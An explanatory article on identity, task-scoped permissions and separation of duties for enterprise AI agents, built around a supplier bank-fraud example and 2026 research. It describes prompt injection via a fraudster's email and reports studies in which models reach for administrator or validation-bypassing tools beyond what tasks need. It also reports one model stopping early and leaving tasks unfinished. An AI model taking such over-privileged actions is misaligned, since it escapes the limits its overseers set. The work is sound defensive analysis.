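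Several readers raised this problem in comments on *Back to the Future*, a post about agent identity by two NIST staff members. David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies argued that "identity is not authority", and that a system should establish authority for each consequential action before it runs. Another reader pointed out that an agent can change tools, delegate to another agent or find a different route to its goal. The agent may then drift from what the person originally authorized, even if every identity and permission along the way is valid.

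Narrower permissions would have blocked this change, and a second person's approval might have caught it. The agent's own identity would help only afterwards, when an investigator could use the run number to find the record of that particular copy of the agent, including the email it had read. If the agent had used a borrowed login, the investigator would first have to establish that an agent was involved.

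### NIST's agent identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs a project on these questions. It began with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which was open for comment from February 5 to April 2, 2026. They asked what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should last or exist only for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organizations. They also asked how to bind an agent's actions to a human authorization.

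The project covers only agents inside a company, where the company can see and control them, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The suggested uses are office work, security and software development, and do not include paying suppliers. The main product will be a practice guide based on a working example that NIST builds in its laboratories with commercial technology.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's (2026) description of a November 10 conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Galluzzo still described the laboratory demonstration as planned. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments through an online resource hub. The center now publishes material and reviews feedback on a rolling basis, without a fixed comment period.

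Fisher and Galluzzo, who both worked on the concept paper, drew on the comments for *Back to the Future*. They write that credential sharing "is a bad idea in all contexts", because accountability depends on verifying both who is carrying out a transaction and what that party may do, and a shared credential defeats the first check. They see the greatest harm in fields such as finance and health care, which depend on non-repudiation (proof of who took an action). An API key, a fixed string of characters that gives a program access to a service, has a similar flaw because it works for anyone who has it.

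They also warn about a less obvious way for an agent to get hold of a login. Some tools let an agent stop in the middle of a task and ask the user for more information. This is useful when an instruction is unclear, but if the agent asks for a password and the user types it in, the agent can impersonate the user from then on. (Fisher and Galluzzo don't think that constant requests for approval are the answer, because people get used to clicking "allow".)

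Their case rests on decades of experience with human and software accounts, and they give no figures on harm from agents with borrowed logins. It is persuasive for supplier records, where the company must be able to tell who changed what. "All contexts" seems a little strong for an agent that tidies one employee's calendar, since a mistake mostly affects that employee. But that employee's login may also open the finance system, and companies would struggle to limit borrowed logins to harmless uses.

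Lack of time is often the obstacle. The OpenID Foundation says that identity teams report having days, not months, to give agents access to company systems. One reader of the NIST post observed that each of these bad practices was once the fastest way to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon. Fisher and Galluzzo similarly say that for consumers the secure path must also be the easy one, which probably applies to employees as well. The series continued in October with Booth's post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

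### Identity products on sale

Vendors are trying to make the secure approach easier. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization*, last updated on November 17, 2026, lists 16 products, 14 of them commercial. One, from Aembit, keeps credentials for other systems away from the agent. Since October 6 it has also covered personal agents that act for employees. Each of these agents gets short-lived credentials and its own identity, which is tied to the employee, and the company can revoke the agent's access without revoking the employee's. The index checks its entries against public sources, including vendors' own sites, but lists its lab results for Aembit as pending.

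IBM's *Agentic AI identity management* offers a broader package of agent identity, delegation, runtime enforcement and audit records, across a company's own data centers and several clouds. IBM says that most organizations manage these in disconnected tools, and that agents acting for users leave records indistinguishable from the users' own. This is sales material, but the OpenID Foundation also reports the problem with records.

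Buying such a product may create a different problem if its form of agent identity is proprietary. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025), who also want delegated authority to replace impersonation, warn that if each vendor develops its own form, developers would have to build a separate connection for each one and companies would have to maintain several security models. A buyer should therefore ask whether the product issues standard tokens that the supplier system can read without the vendor's help.

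### What kind of actor an agent is

Fisher and Galluzzo want companies to treat agents as "first-class entities", each with its own identifier, credentials and permissions. The OpenID Foundation's most important recommendation is likewise to give agents distinct identities. But people who agree that agents shouldn't borrow passwords still disagree about what an agent's identity represents.

Another approach treats an agent as an extension of its user, much as SP 800-53 treats a process as acting on a user's behalf. A commenter from the company Atsign describes a mild version, in which each agent gets a name under the person or role it works for. The log then shows that Alice's agent, rather than Alice herself, acted on her authority. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Better Identity Coalition similarly told NIST that people should be able to delegate specific tasks without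 exposing their own credentials.

Aegis Labs (2026) rejects both approaches. In its response to the concept paper, it argues that systems designed for people and service accounts do not extend cleanly to autonomous agents, which it calls a third class of actor that needs its own authorization model. SpruceID, which builds digital identity software, also calls agents a new class of digital actor and proposes signed authorization policies that can travel with them between systems. Both organizations have their own designs to promote. Khoury and Cerda, in *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, instead support building on existing identity standards.

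The example token is compatible with any of these views because it names both Okafor and the agent. If the agent is an extension of Okafor, its access should end the day Okafor leaves the company. If it is an entity in its own right, it stays in place under its owner, and another clerk can delegate work to it. The extension view is also hard to apply when an agent works for nobody in particular or for several people at once. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for more than one party within a single task, but a token has room for only one subject.

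The extension view is harder to apply when many copies of one agent are running. At the end of the month, the company might run 200 copies of the supplier-records agent, several of them for Okafor. Okafor's name wouldn't distinguish those copies, so they need another identifier. Registering and reviewing every copy as a full entity would overwhelm the owner. It makes more sense to register the agent once and give each copy a run number. SPIFFE alone doesn't do this, because copies of a program normally share one SPIFFE name. Sharing a name rarely matters for conventional software, but copies of an agent may behave differently depending on what they have read, and an investigator needs to know which one opened the fraudster's email. Aegis Labs has a point here, although one extra field in the token seems enough to address it.

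A sub-agent that lives for four seconds causes the opposite problem. Nobody can register it by hand or review its access every quarter, and it will usually be gone before anyone could revoke it. The extension view handles this fairly well, because the sub-agent receives a smaller part of Okafor's authority. A first-class identity also works if the system creates it automatically from a template and assigns it the parent agent's owner. Such a short-lived identity fits less well with Aegis Labs' description of agents as having durable identity. Arguably, a sub-agent needs a name only if it holds its own token. If it only returns text to its parent, an entry in the parent's record should be enough.

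The case for a new class is strongest when a company replaces the model under an existing account. A new clerk would get a new account, but the supplier-records agent keeps its name, owner and permissions even though a different model now makes its decisions. An auditor can't see the change in a log that identifies the agent only as Okafor's. A first-class identity doesn't solve this unless it includes the model. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) recommends a short-lived identity bound to a signature of the agent's current code and model, so that replacing either one requires a new identity.

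That is stricter than most companies could manage with a model they rent, because they don't have the model to sign and can only record the version that the provider reports. It may also be incomplete, because the OpenID Foundation points out that two agents on the same model can behave in fundamentally different ways if their instructions or context differ. A workable compromise would be to keep the agent's name, record the model and instruction versions with every action, and have the owner review the agent's access when either changes. Software teams already track versions in a similar way, so this case calls for more careful records but perhaps not for a new kind of actor. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this position among people who answered a separate NIST request on agent security. They widely agreed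 that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

An agent on an employee's laptop seems to fit the extension view best, because it runs under the employee's account, uses the employee's files and open sessions, and often does small jobs the employee would otherwise do by hand. Fisher and Galluzzo object that it can then impersonate the employee and use everything the employee can reach. Giving the agent a separate name does not fully solve this, because a program running under someone's account can usually read that person's files, including stored keys. The agent could still use the employee's credentials, and the employee could use the agent's.

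The agent's name is reliable only if something on the laptop keeps the agent separate from the employee. Fisher and Galluzzo suggest running the agent in a tightly controlled container, and the OpenID Foundation recommends that it obtain short-lived tokens from a company service instead of reusing the employee's sessions. Until a company has such a separation, it would be wise to keep laptop agents away from supplier bank details and any other records where the company may have to prove who made a change.

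## Limiting an agent's permissions to the task at hand

The agent that changed supplier 4471's bank account had permission to update the whole supplier record, although Okafor had asked only for corrections to postal addresses. Under least privilege, the agent should have been able to update only the address fields.

### Why companies settled for job roles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for designing secure systems. One was that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges needed to complete the job. Another was that a system should refuse access by default, so someone has to justify each permission rather than each refusal.

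"The job" could mean an occupation or a single piece of work. Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example divides access by occupation. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger lists for certain flights. Most companies did the same. An administrator defines a role such as records clerk once, attaches permissions to it and assigns it to every new clerk.

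Narrower permissions would have been impractical for people, because someone would have had to check whether each email to Okafor concerned an address or a bank account and change Okafor's permissions to match. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) attributes the compromise to the human time and coordination this would take. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that changing access while people are working makes a system much more complex. If an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it, the work may suffer, but letting that person finish may expose the contents.

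The result is a lot of access that nobody uses. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the software platform GitHub had more access than they needed. Companies can tolerate this when the user is a clerk, who has little time or reason to explore the rest of the system.

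### Why a role fits an agent badly

An agent's tasks vary more than a clerk's, so a role that covers all of them has to be broad, and it tends to grow. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job is only to look things up. The team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, grants more write access than it intended, and rarely reviews that access afterward.

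Unneeded permissions are also more dangerous when an agent holds them, because it can do a lot before anyone checks its work. If an attacker tricks the agent with planted text, they can use every permission in the role, including those unrelated to the current task.

An agent may also use access it doesn't need without anyone deceiving it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks in fields such as business, databases and health care. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three were ordinary, and the other three had more power than the task needed, such as administrator access or a way around validation. The ordinary tools sometimes failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the model had five turns to finish.

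Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool while an ordinary one was still untried. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of the scenarios, and the small open model Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Much of the problem came from how the models responded to errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but it turned to one in 13 more after trying a single ordinary tool, and in another 35 after trying two. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that behaves well in a demonstration will keep doing so when a system is down.

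Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help either. After such training, one model's score for harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This may be because using an administrator's tool to correct an address doesn't look harmful. Training aimed at privilege itself worked better and cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%, which is still far too high for an agent that handles supplier records.

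In these simulations the ordinary tools were always good enough, which is not always true in real systems. Still, if a model may use any access it has when its first attempt fails, the safest approach is to limit that access.

### Five levels at which to narrow access

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels at which a company can limit an agent. The table applies them to Okafor's request to correct postal addresses.

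| Level | What the company decides | Limit for the address task |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Which tools the agent can see | The mailbox and the supplier file, but not the payment system |
| Call | Which operations it may carry out with them | Read and update a supplier record, but not create or delete one |
| Argument | Which values it may put into a call | Only the address fields, and only for suppliers on Okafor's list |
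| Data | What comes back | The supplier's name and address, with the bank account number hidden |
| Delegation | What it may pass to another agent | Permission to look up one supplier's registered address, for one minute |

The first two levels would not have protected supplier 4471, because the agent needed both access to the supplier file and permission to update its records. Only the limit on arguments can allow a new address but block a new bank account. Business software commonly lacks this protection, as a single "update supplier" permission often covers every field.

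Even a limit on arguments doesn't ensure that their values are correct. If a fraudster asks the agent to send a supplier's mail to a different address, the request uses a permitted field and looks like any other correction. The limit confines the damage to postal addresses, but the company still needs a way to check them.

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to enforce these limits. A check close to the model has more information about the task, but the agent may be able to bypass it by reaching the supplier file another way. A check inside the supplier system is harder to avoid, but that system often has information only about whose credential the agent is using, not about what Okafor asked for. They recommend checks at several points. For the address task, a small program between the agent and the supplier file could reject changes to any field except the address, provided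 the agent has no credential that works without that program.

### Working out permissions from the written task

Someone still has to choose the limits for each task. An agent makes this easier than a clerk does, because its task usually arrives as text that software can read. In Noyan's design, a gate separate from the agent works out the permissions before the agent starts:

1. Okafor submits the task: "Correct the postal addresses of the suppliers on this list." The agent holds no credentials yet.
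2. The gate looks up the role ceiling, which is the most access that any task in Okafor's department may have.
3. A classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into categories, reads the task. It gives each permission a score from 0 to 1 for how confident it is that the task needs that permission.
4. The gate compares each score with a threshold. In the configuration Noyan recommends, a high-risk permission needs at least 0.8, a medium-risk one 0.6 and a low-risk one 0.4.
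5. The gate keeps the permissions that pass the threshold and fall under the ceiling. It then removes any combination that company policy forbids.
6. A credential service gives the agent what is left. When the task ends, so does the access.

Suppose the classifier gives 0.93 to updating addresses, 0.12 to changing bank details and 0.55 to emailing suppliers. If the first two are high-risk and the third is medium-risk, the agent can update addresses but not bank details, so the fraudster's email fails. But the agent can't email suppliers either, so it can't ask for the postcode if a new address is missing one.

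The order of these steps provides much of the protection. The classifier reads Okafor's request before the agent opens any email, so a sentence planted in an email arrives too late to widen the agent's permissions.

This is a form of just-in-time access, which a company grants for one task and withdraws when the task ends. Companies already use it for human administrators, who request extra permissions for an hour or two and often need a colleague's approval. Microsoft recommends something similar for agents. The agent keeps one identity and a minimal role, receives extra permissions for a particular task and then loses them automatically. The expiry has to be automatic because temporary access with no end date becomes permanent in practice. Noyan adds the step of working out which permissions to grant from the content of the task.

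### How well it worked on 600 tasks

Noyan evaluated the design on 600 written tasks set in a fictional company with six departments, including finance, engineering and legal. A language model labeled each task with the fewest permissions it needed, from a set of 15 such as reading a database or sending external email. An independent expert's labels agreed almost perfectly with the model's.

The main classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for a company to run on its own machines. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks, which took about fourteen minutes, and tested it on the other 100. Noyan measured exposure by giving each permission one to three points according to its risk, and an agent with all 15 permissions had an exposure score of 31.

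| What the agent received | Average risk points held | Reduction | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every permission | 31.0 | None | 0% |
| The department's role ceiling | 22.4 | 27.9% | 2% |
| The classifier's choice | 4.9 | 84.2% | 21% |
| The classifier's choice, within the ceiling | 4.9 | 84.4% | 23% |

The headline figure of 84.4% compares the system with an agent that can do everything. It also counts every permission removed as a gain, including those the task needed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. The comparison with roles is more useful. Task scoping removed 78% of the exposure that the role ceiling had left, and only about half a percentage point of what remained was surplus. So roles leave agents with far more access than their tasks need, at least in this company.

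Before running the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the 15 types) had to be at least 0.90. No configuration met both conditions. The recommended one reached a precision of 0.915, but 21% of tasks lacked a needed permission.

Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, with six worked examples in its instructions. It withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks, but it granted at least one surplus permission in 42%, compared with 23% for RoBERTa-large at comparable thresholds. Noyan concludes that the gate can stay small while the agents it limits grow more capable, since it only has to interpret the request. That is plausible, but Haiku was a small model even at its release, so the test doesn't show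 how much better the strongest models would do.

The other two parts of the design contributed little. Adding the role ceiling to the classifier changed the outcome of two tasks, and in both it removed a permission that the task needed. The rules forbidding certain combinations never triggered when RoBERTa-large was the classifier, though they could still matter if the classifier failed.

Noyan blames the remaining errors mostly on permissions that are too coarse. A single permission covered reading both harmless and confidential data from the database, and it accounted for 34% of the surplus risk. Replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed rule improved precision to 0.940 and reduced the share of tasks missing a permission they needed to 18%. But coarseness explains the surplus permissions better than the missing ones, which were spread almost evenly over twelve types,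 so splitting one or two permissions would not fix them.

With 100 test tasks, the true share of tasks left without enough permissions could plausibly be from 14% to 30%. Noyan also tested the classifier on the same six departments it was trained on, so it might do worse in a new one. Every test task was legitimate, and Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can influence the task description can make the classifier grant too many permissions.

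This is a serious problem for the agent that answers suppliers' emails overnight. Nobody writes a task for it, so the incoming email is the nearest thing to a task description. If the gate worked out permissions from that text, a fraudster could in effect request access to the bank details by asking for them to be changed. It would be much safer to give this agent a narrow set of permissions fixed in advance and leave anything else for a person.

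### Making privilege part of the agent's planning

Noyan's gate fixes an agent's access before the agent starts, but some tasks turn out to need more along the way. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose elastic least privilege, in which the agent starts with a small baseline of access and can get more, up to a limit its owner has set. Each increase expires and uses up part of a budget that refills over time.

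The agent sees the prices before it chooses a tool. The cost per minute of everything it has borrowed is

*cost* = *s* × Σ(*h* × *w*)

Here *w* is the power of each permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent gets closer to a combination of access that the company forbids. The system always refuses the forbidden combination itself. The agent can return a permission early to stop paying for it.

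In one example, a coding agent has to repair failing software with a budget of 600 units, which refills at 5 units a minute. Read access to the code costs 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together cost 12. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, borrows write access for another six at a slightly higher price, and then returns both permissions. The repair costs 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240.

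The budget also limits an agent that ignores the prices. The agent's borrowed power, multiplied by the minutes it holds that power, can't exceed the starting budget plus refills and anything extra the owner approves. In the example, the limit without the owner's approval is 900 in an hour (600 + 60 × 5). This holds even if an attacker controls the model, as long as the agent has no other route to the same systems.

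However, the budget limits how long the agent holds access, not how much harm it does in that time. Changing a supplier's bank account takes a second, so a few minutes of write access, which uses little of the budget, would be enough for the fraudster. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa recognize this and say that access should be forbidden or need approval at each use if its misuse can't be undone. For accounts payable, that exception covers the most important cases. The budget seems better suited to work such as reading files, where the damage grows with the amount of access.

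The proposal is still a concept, and the numbers in the example are illustrative. But the same three researchers and a colleague have since tested one part of it by checking whether an agent behaves differently when it can see how powerful its tools are. For *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), they ran the 544 scenarios from Yang and colleagues on eight models in October. They added a note to each tool's description with its type of access and a privilege rating from 1 to 10, which the models were free to ignore.

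On the large open model Qwen3.5-397B, the notes halved the rate of over-privileged choices, from 38.4% to 19.1%. A similar note about response times didn't reduce the rate on any model, so the reduction came from the information about privilege. But much of the improvement was only a delay, because Qwen3.5-397B often used a powerful tool anyway after trying all the ordinary ones. The share of scenarios in which it used a powerful tool at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%, although every ordinary tool would have worked on a second try.

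The results improved further with an added instruction to prefer the least privilege and to retry ordinary tools first. With both the notes and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of the tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8% with neither, but it still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of the scenarios. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues conclude that making privilege visible to the model can complement enforcement but can't replace it.

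Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, almost never chose a powerful tool too early, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without the notes or the instruction. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A company would probably prefer this to an agent that uses administrator access too early, but someone would still have to finish the tasks.

### What narrow permissions cost

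The biggest drawback of limiting permissions is that the agent can't finish some legitimate work. Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 tasks a day and 23% of the tasks need a permission the agent lacks, as in Noyan's full system. If an employee needs two minutes to deal with each one, that takes nearly eight hours a day. Employees may also get used to clicking "allow", as Fisher and Galluzzo warn. According to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, one vendor found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, though many of those requests were presumably reasonable.

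The gate itself adds little delay compared with a request that waits overnight for a person. Noyan cites published figures of 0.6 to 1 second before Claude Haiku 4.5 starts to answer, and less for a model like RoBERTa-large, though nobody has timed the two side by side on this job. A second matters little when an agent spends minutes on a task.

Vague instructions make it harder to decide which permissions an agent needs. "Sort out supplier 4471" might refer to an address, a duplicate record or an unpaid bill, and each needs different access. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app has a fixed set of functions, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, and others can check the list against the code. For an agent, the only guide is the user's request, which often leaves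 a lot out and may change partway through the task.

In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on an entry in a software project's issue tracker. The agent only needs to open that entry and write in its comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the same entry. By now the agent has read text from strangers, so letting everything it has read influence its new permissions is risky. The company could clear the agent's memory, which is safe but loses whatever the agent had learned. It could instead work out the new permissions from the user's second message alone, which would avoid some of this loss, but a message like "now do the same for the other one" makes no sense without the first.

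Finally, someone has to write and maintain the policy. Noyan's classifier needed 500 labeled examples for 15 permissions, and a company would have to retrain it when the company's rules changed. If the finance software has only one permission for updating suppliers, someone also has to build the check that distinguishes address changes from bank account changes. A company can reduce the risk of mistakes by first running the gate in what Noyan calls observe-only mode, which logs what the gate would have refused without blocking anything. The logs would show which tasks the gate misjudges, but the agents would keep their broad access in the meantime.

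### Whether this defeats the purpose of an agent

One objection to least privilege is that companies buy agents to handle work that nobody planned in detail. If someone has to predict every permission, a script might do just as well. Christodorescu and colleagues accept that the conflict is real, since more access generally helps an agent do its job and least privilege takes access away.

I think the objection is weaker than it sounds for accounts payable, because most of the agent's flexibility is in how it reads and reasons.

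An address correction can arrive as a scanned letter, a forwarded email or a complaint about missing mail, so handling it takes an agent that can interpret all of these, which a script couldn't do. But the result is always a change to the same few fields. The agent's write access can therefore be limited to those fields without restricting how it interprets the documents.

This also suggests a simpler approach than a classifier: the company could define a fixed set of permissions for each common type of task, such as correcting an address or matching an invoice, and let Okafor choose the type. Microsoft similarly advises building roles around small tasks instead of teams or job titles. The fixed sets handle unusual requests badly, but they need no training data, and a fraudster's wording can't affect them.

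The objection is stronger for open-ended work. If a company asks an agent to find out why its website is slow, nobody knows at the start whether the cause is a database, a network setting or a faulty update. Narrow permissions would stop the agent repeatedly, and broad ones would let it change almost anything. A reasonable compromise is to let it read fairly widely, though not customers' data or passwords, and to grant write access for a short time once it has found the fault. The agent would then have to stop when its work becomes risky, which is also when a person could most usefully review its plan.

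## Keeping conflicting duties apart when agents direct other agents

Limiting each agent to its task does not determine which tasks one agent may combine. An agent with almost no permissions can still do a great deal if it can hand work to agents with more permissions.

### How companies look for conflicts today

Companies usually start from a table of duties that nobody may hold together, such as changing supplier bank details and releasing payments. Most business software grants permissions through roles, so the company marks the two matching roles as mutually exclusive. A program then checks each account separately and reports any that have both.

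*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri) traces separation of duties in computer security to Saltzer and Schroeder, who credited Roger Needham with observing that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one. Clark and Wilson (1987) then made it one of two main protections for business data. The other was to let users change data only through approved procedures, which keep the records consistent with one another. But software can't check what is actually in a warehouse, so consistent records may still be false. Clark and Wilson wanted different people to carry out the steps of a task so that the records would also match the real world.

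Li and colleagues give the example of a purchase with four steps: ordering the goods, matching the invoice to the order, confirming the delivery and authorizing the payment. Their suggested rules are that at least three people must take part and that nobody may both order the goods and authorize the payment.

A table of forbidden pairs of duties can still let too few people complete a task. Suppose Alice can confirm deliveries and authorize payments, while Bob can place orders and match invoices. Neither can both order and pay, so a table that forbids only that pair shows no violation. Yet together they can complete a purchase, although the company wanted three people involved. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish the policy, which is how many people a task must involve, from the role exclusions meant to enforce it. Checking accounts against the exclusions is quick, but proving that the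 exclusions achieve the policy is much harder, and no known method is fast in every case.

The most common policy, that no one person can complete the whole task, is easy to check directly. The company combines each person's permissions and looks for anyone who has the full set needed for the task. With agents, most of the difficulty is in deciding which permissions to combine.

### Never both roles, or never both steps

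A static rule bars anyone from holding both duties. A dynamic rule lets a person hold both but not use them on the same transaction. For example, two clerks can both enter invoices and release payments, as long as each pays only invoices the other entered. This suits small departments, but the system has to record who did each step.

Businesses were using dynamic rules decades ago. Nash and Poland described one in commercial use that the US government's computer security criteria of the time could not enforce on their own. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which applied a sensible form of separation of duties but failed Clark and Wilson's rules. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, found no single accepted meaning of "separation of duty", so a company should say which kind of rule it means.

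The difference matters a lot for agents with just-in-time access. Li and colleagues give the example of Bob, who orders some goods, loses the permission to order and then receives the permission to authorize payments. Bob can now pay for the earlier order, though he never held both permissions at once. Companies can handle such cases by hand because people rarely change jobs. An agent whose permissions change with every task might be in Bob's position several times an hour, and a static check would miss the conflict each time.

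The term "dynamic separation of duty" can be misleading. The main US standard for role-based access uses it for a rule that stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session. The user can get around this by logging out and back in with the other role. Li and colleagues conclude that the rule serves least privilege and doesn't separate duties. It would barely restrain an agent that opens a new session for each task.

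### Adding up what an agent can reach

*MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that delegate, describes how products such as Claude Code and Codex divide work. A main agent splits a task among sub-agents. Each sub-agent has its own instructions, working memory and short list of permitted tools, and returns its result to the main agent.

This is a good design by the standards of least privilege, since no sub-agent has more tools than it needs. But the main agent looks nearly powerless in an account-by-account check, because its main power is to assign work to other agents.

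A better check would use the agent's *effective duties*, meaning its own duties plus those of every agent it can direct without an independent check. This includes agents it directs through other agents. An independent check is a decision by someone whom the agent can't instruct, based on evidence that the agent didn't supply. (Whether another AI could make that decision is a separate question.) In symbols, if *D*(*a*) is the set of duties that agent *a* holds itself, its effective duties are

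*E*(*a*) = *D*(*a*) ∪ *D*(*b*₁) ∪ *D*(*b*₂) ∪ …

where *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on are all the agents that *a* can reach without passing an independent check. There is a conflict if *E*(*a*) contains a forbidden pair.

Suppose the accounts payable department sets up a directing agent to deal with suppliers' emails. It can read the mailbox but can't edit supplier records or pay anyone. When an email requires either of those actions, the directing agent passes the work to a bank-details agent or a payments agent, both of which follow its instructions.

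| Agent | Own duties | Check of the account | Effective duties | Check of effective duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directing agent | Read suppliers' emails | Passes | Read emails, change bank details, release payments | Conflict |
| Bank-details agent | Change bank details | Passes | Change bank details | Passes |
| Payments agent | Release payments | Passes | Release payments | Passes |

A fraudster now writes that supplier 4471 has changed banks and that its last invoice is overdue. The directing agent tells the bank-details agent to update the supplier's bank details, then tells the payments agent to pay the invoice. Both agents stay within their roles, and the directing agent is entitled to make both requests. This is the altered-payee scheme that the three clerks' duties were meant to prevent, yet every account in the department complies with the conflict table.

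Permission to create new agents needs the same treatment. If the directing agent can start a sub-agent and choose its tools, the directing agent effectively holds every duty it could give that sub-agent, even if it has never done so.

### Which check removes the conflict

The conflict disappears if the directing agent can't complete one of the two duties without an independent check. The company could put the check on changes to bank details. The supplier system would store the new account number as pending until an employee had confirmed the change by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. The directing agent could still request a change but not make one. Its effective duties would then be reading emails and releasing payments, a combination allowed in the table.

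Checking the payment would also remove the conflict, but only if the approver can see that the account number is new. Otherwise the approver sees a real supplier, a genuine invoice and the right amount, and has no reason to refuse. It is probably better to check the change of bank details, because the fraud starts there. These changes are also likely to be much rarer than payments, so the employee would have time to make the call.

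Some apparent checks leave the conflict in place. If the payments agent compares the account number with the supplier file, the two will match because the bank-details agent has just changed the file. If it asks the directing agent whether the change was genuine, the answer will be based on the fraudster's email. Splitting the directing agent in two, one for records and one for payments, works only if no third agent directs both.

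Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) demonstrates a system that automatically limits an agent to the permissions it shares with the user it is working for, so delegation can reduce the user's access but never expand it. Suppose Okafor, who may change bank details but not release payments, asks the payments agent to release one. The agent may release payments, but Okafor may not, so the system refuses.

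This solution is attractive because it reuses the existing separation between the clerks. However, it gives no protection if the user holds both duties, and there are no user permissions to compare when an agent works overnight on no particular user's behalf. A stricter version would include every agent in the chain in the overlap. The directing agent would then need both permissions itself before the other agents could use them on its behalf, so the ordinary account check would find the conflict. But directing agents would have to hold more permissions than they do now.

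Another option is a dynamic rule. For example, the payment system could refuse to pay a supplier if the agent requesting the payment also requested a recent change to that supplier's bank details. The company has to define "the same transaction" carefully. If the rule covers only a single invoice, the fraudster can ask for the change on Monday and send an invoice on Friday. If it tracks the run number instead of the agent, a new copy of the same agent will pass. The rule also needs a record of which agent directed each request. The nested `act` fields in a token can supply this record, but the company would still have to build the rule.

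### Chains that cross several business systems

So far all three agents have worked in one department, but the problem is harder to find when each agent belongs to a different system with its own administrators. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a global technology company that used agents in Salesforce for sales, Oracle for accounting, SAP for purchasing and Workday for staff pay. When a deal closed, the agents posted the revenue, bought outside services to fulfill the contract and updated the sales commissions. Each agent had passed a review by its own platform's security team.

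After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases in which the commission exceeded the deal's margin after the cost of the outside services. No single system showed a conflict on its own. Acciarri and Sullivan don't name the company, and they work for PwC, which sells advice on such problems, so the case is best read as an illustration of how this can happen.

This case also shows a limit of effective duties. Adding up the duties along the chain would have revealed that a closed deal could lead to a purchase and a commission without anyone reviewing the whole. But the check would have reported a conflict only if the table of forbidden pairs contained a suitable one, such as closing deals and setting commissions. A team that draws up a table for one system has little reason to include a duty from another. Nobody in this case needed to steal anything. The process lacked a review of whether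 the deal made money, which a table of forbidden pairs doesn't provide.

To check a chain across systems, a company could proceed as follows:

1. List every agent, including those that employees have built themselves with simple tools and that the IT department may not know about.
2. Give each duty one name across all systems, since "change supplier bank details" may be a differently named permission in each.
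3. Record which agents can set off work by which others, and which of these links have an independent check.
4. Follow the unchecked links from each agent, add up the duties and compare them with the table.
5. Repeat this whenever a permission or a link changes.

Finding the links between agents is harder than tracing them. Fifty agents have at most 2,450 direct links (50 × 49), which a computer can trace almost instantly, but one agent can trigger another without sending it a message. In the sales example, a change in a deal's status may be enough. Microsoft similarly advises companies to analyze permissions together, because several reasonable roles can combine to allow a harmful series of actions.

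The method also works only within one company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organization governs every agent from those that several organizations share and those on the open internet. A company can inspect and change every link only in the first kind. If a supplier's agent negotiates with the company's agent, the company can't calculate what the supplier's agent can reach. The company would be safer treating anything that agent sends as an outsider's request, as it would an email, and putting an independent check before any sensitive duty the request could trigger.

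### Least autonomy

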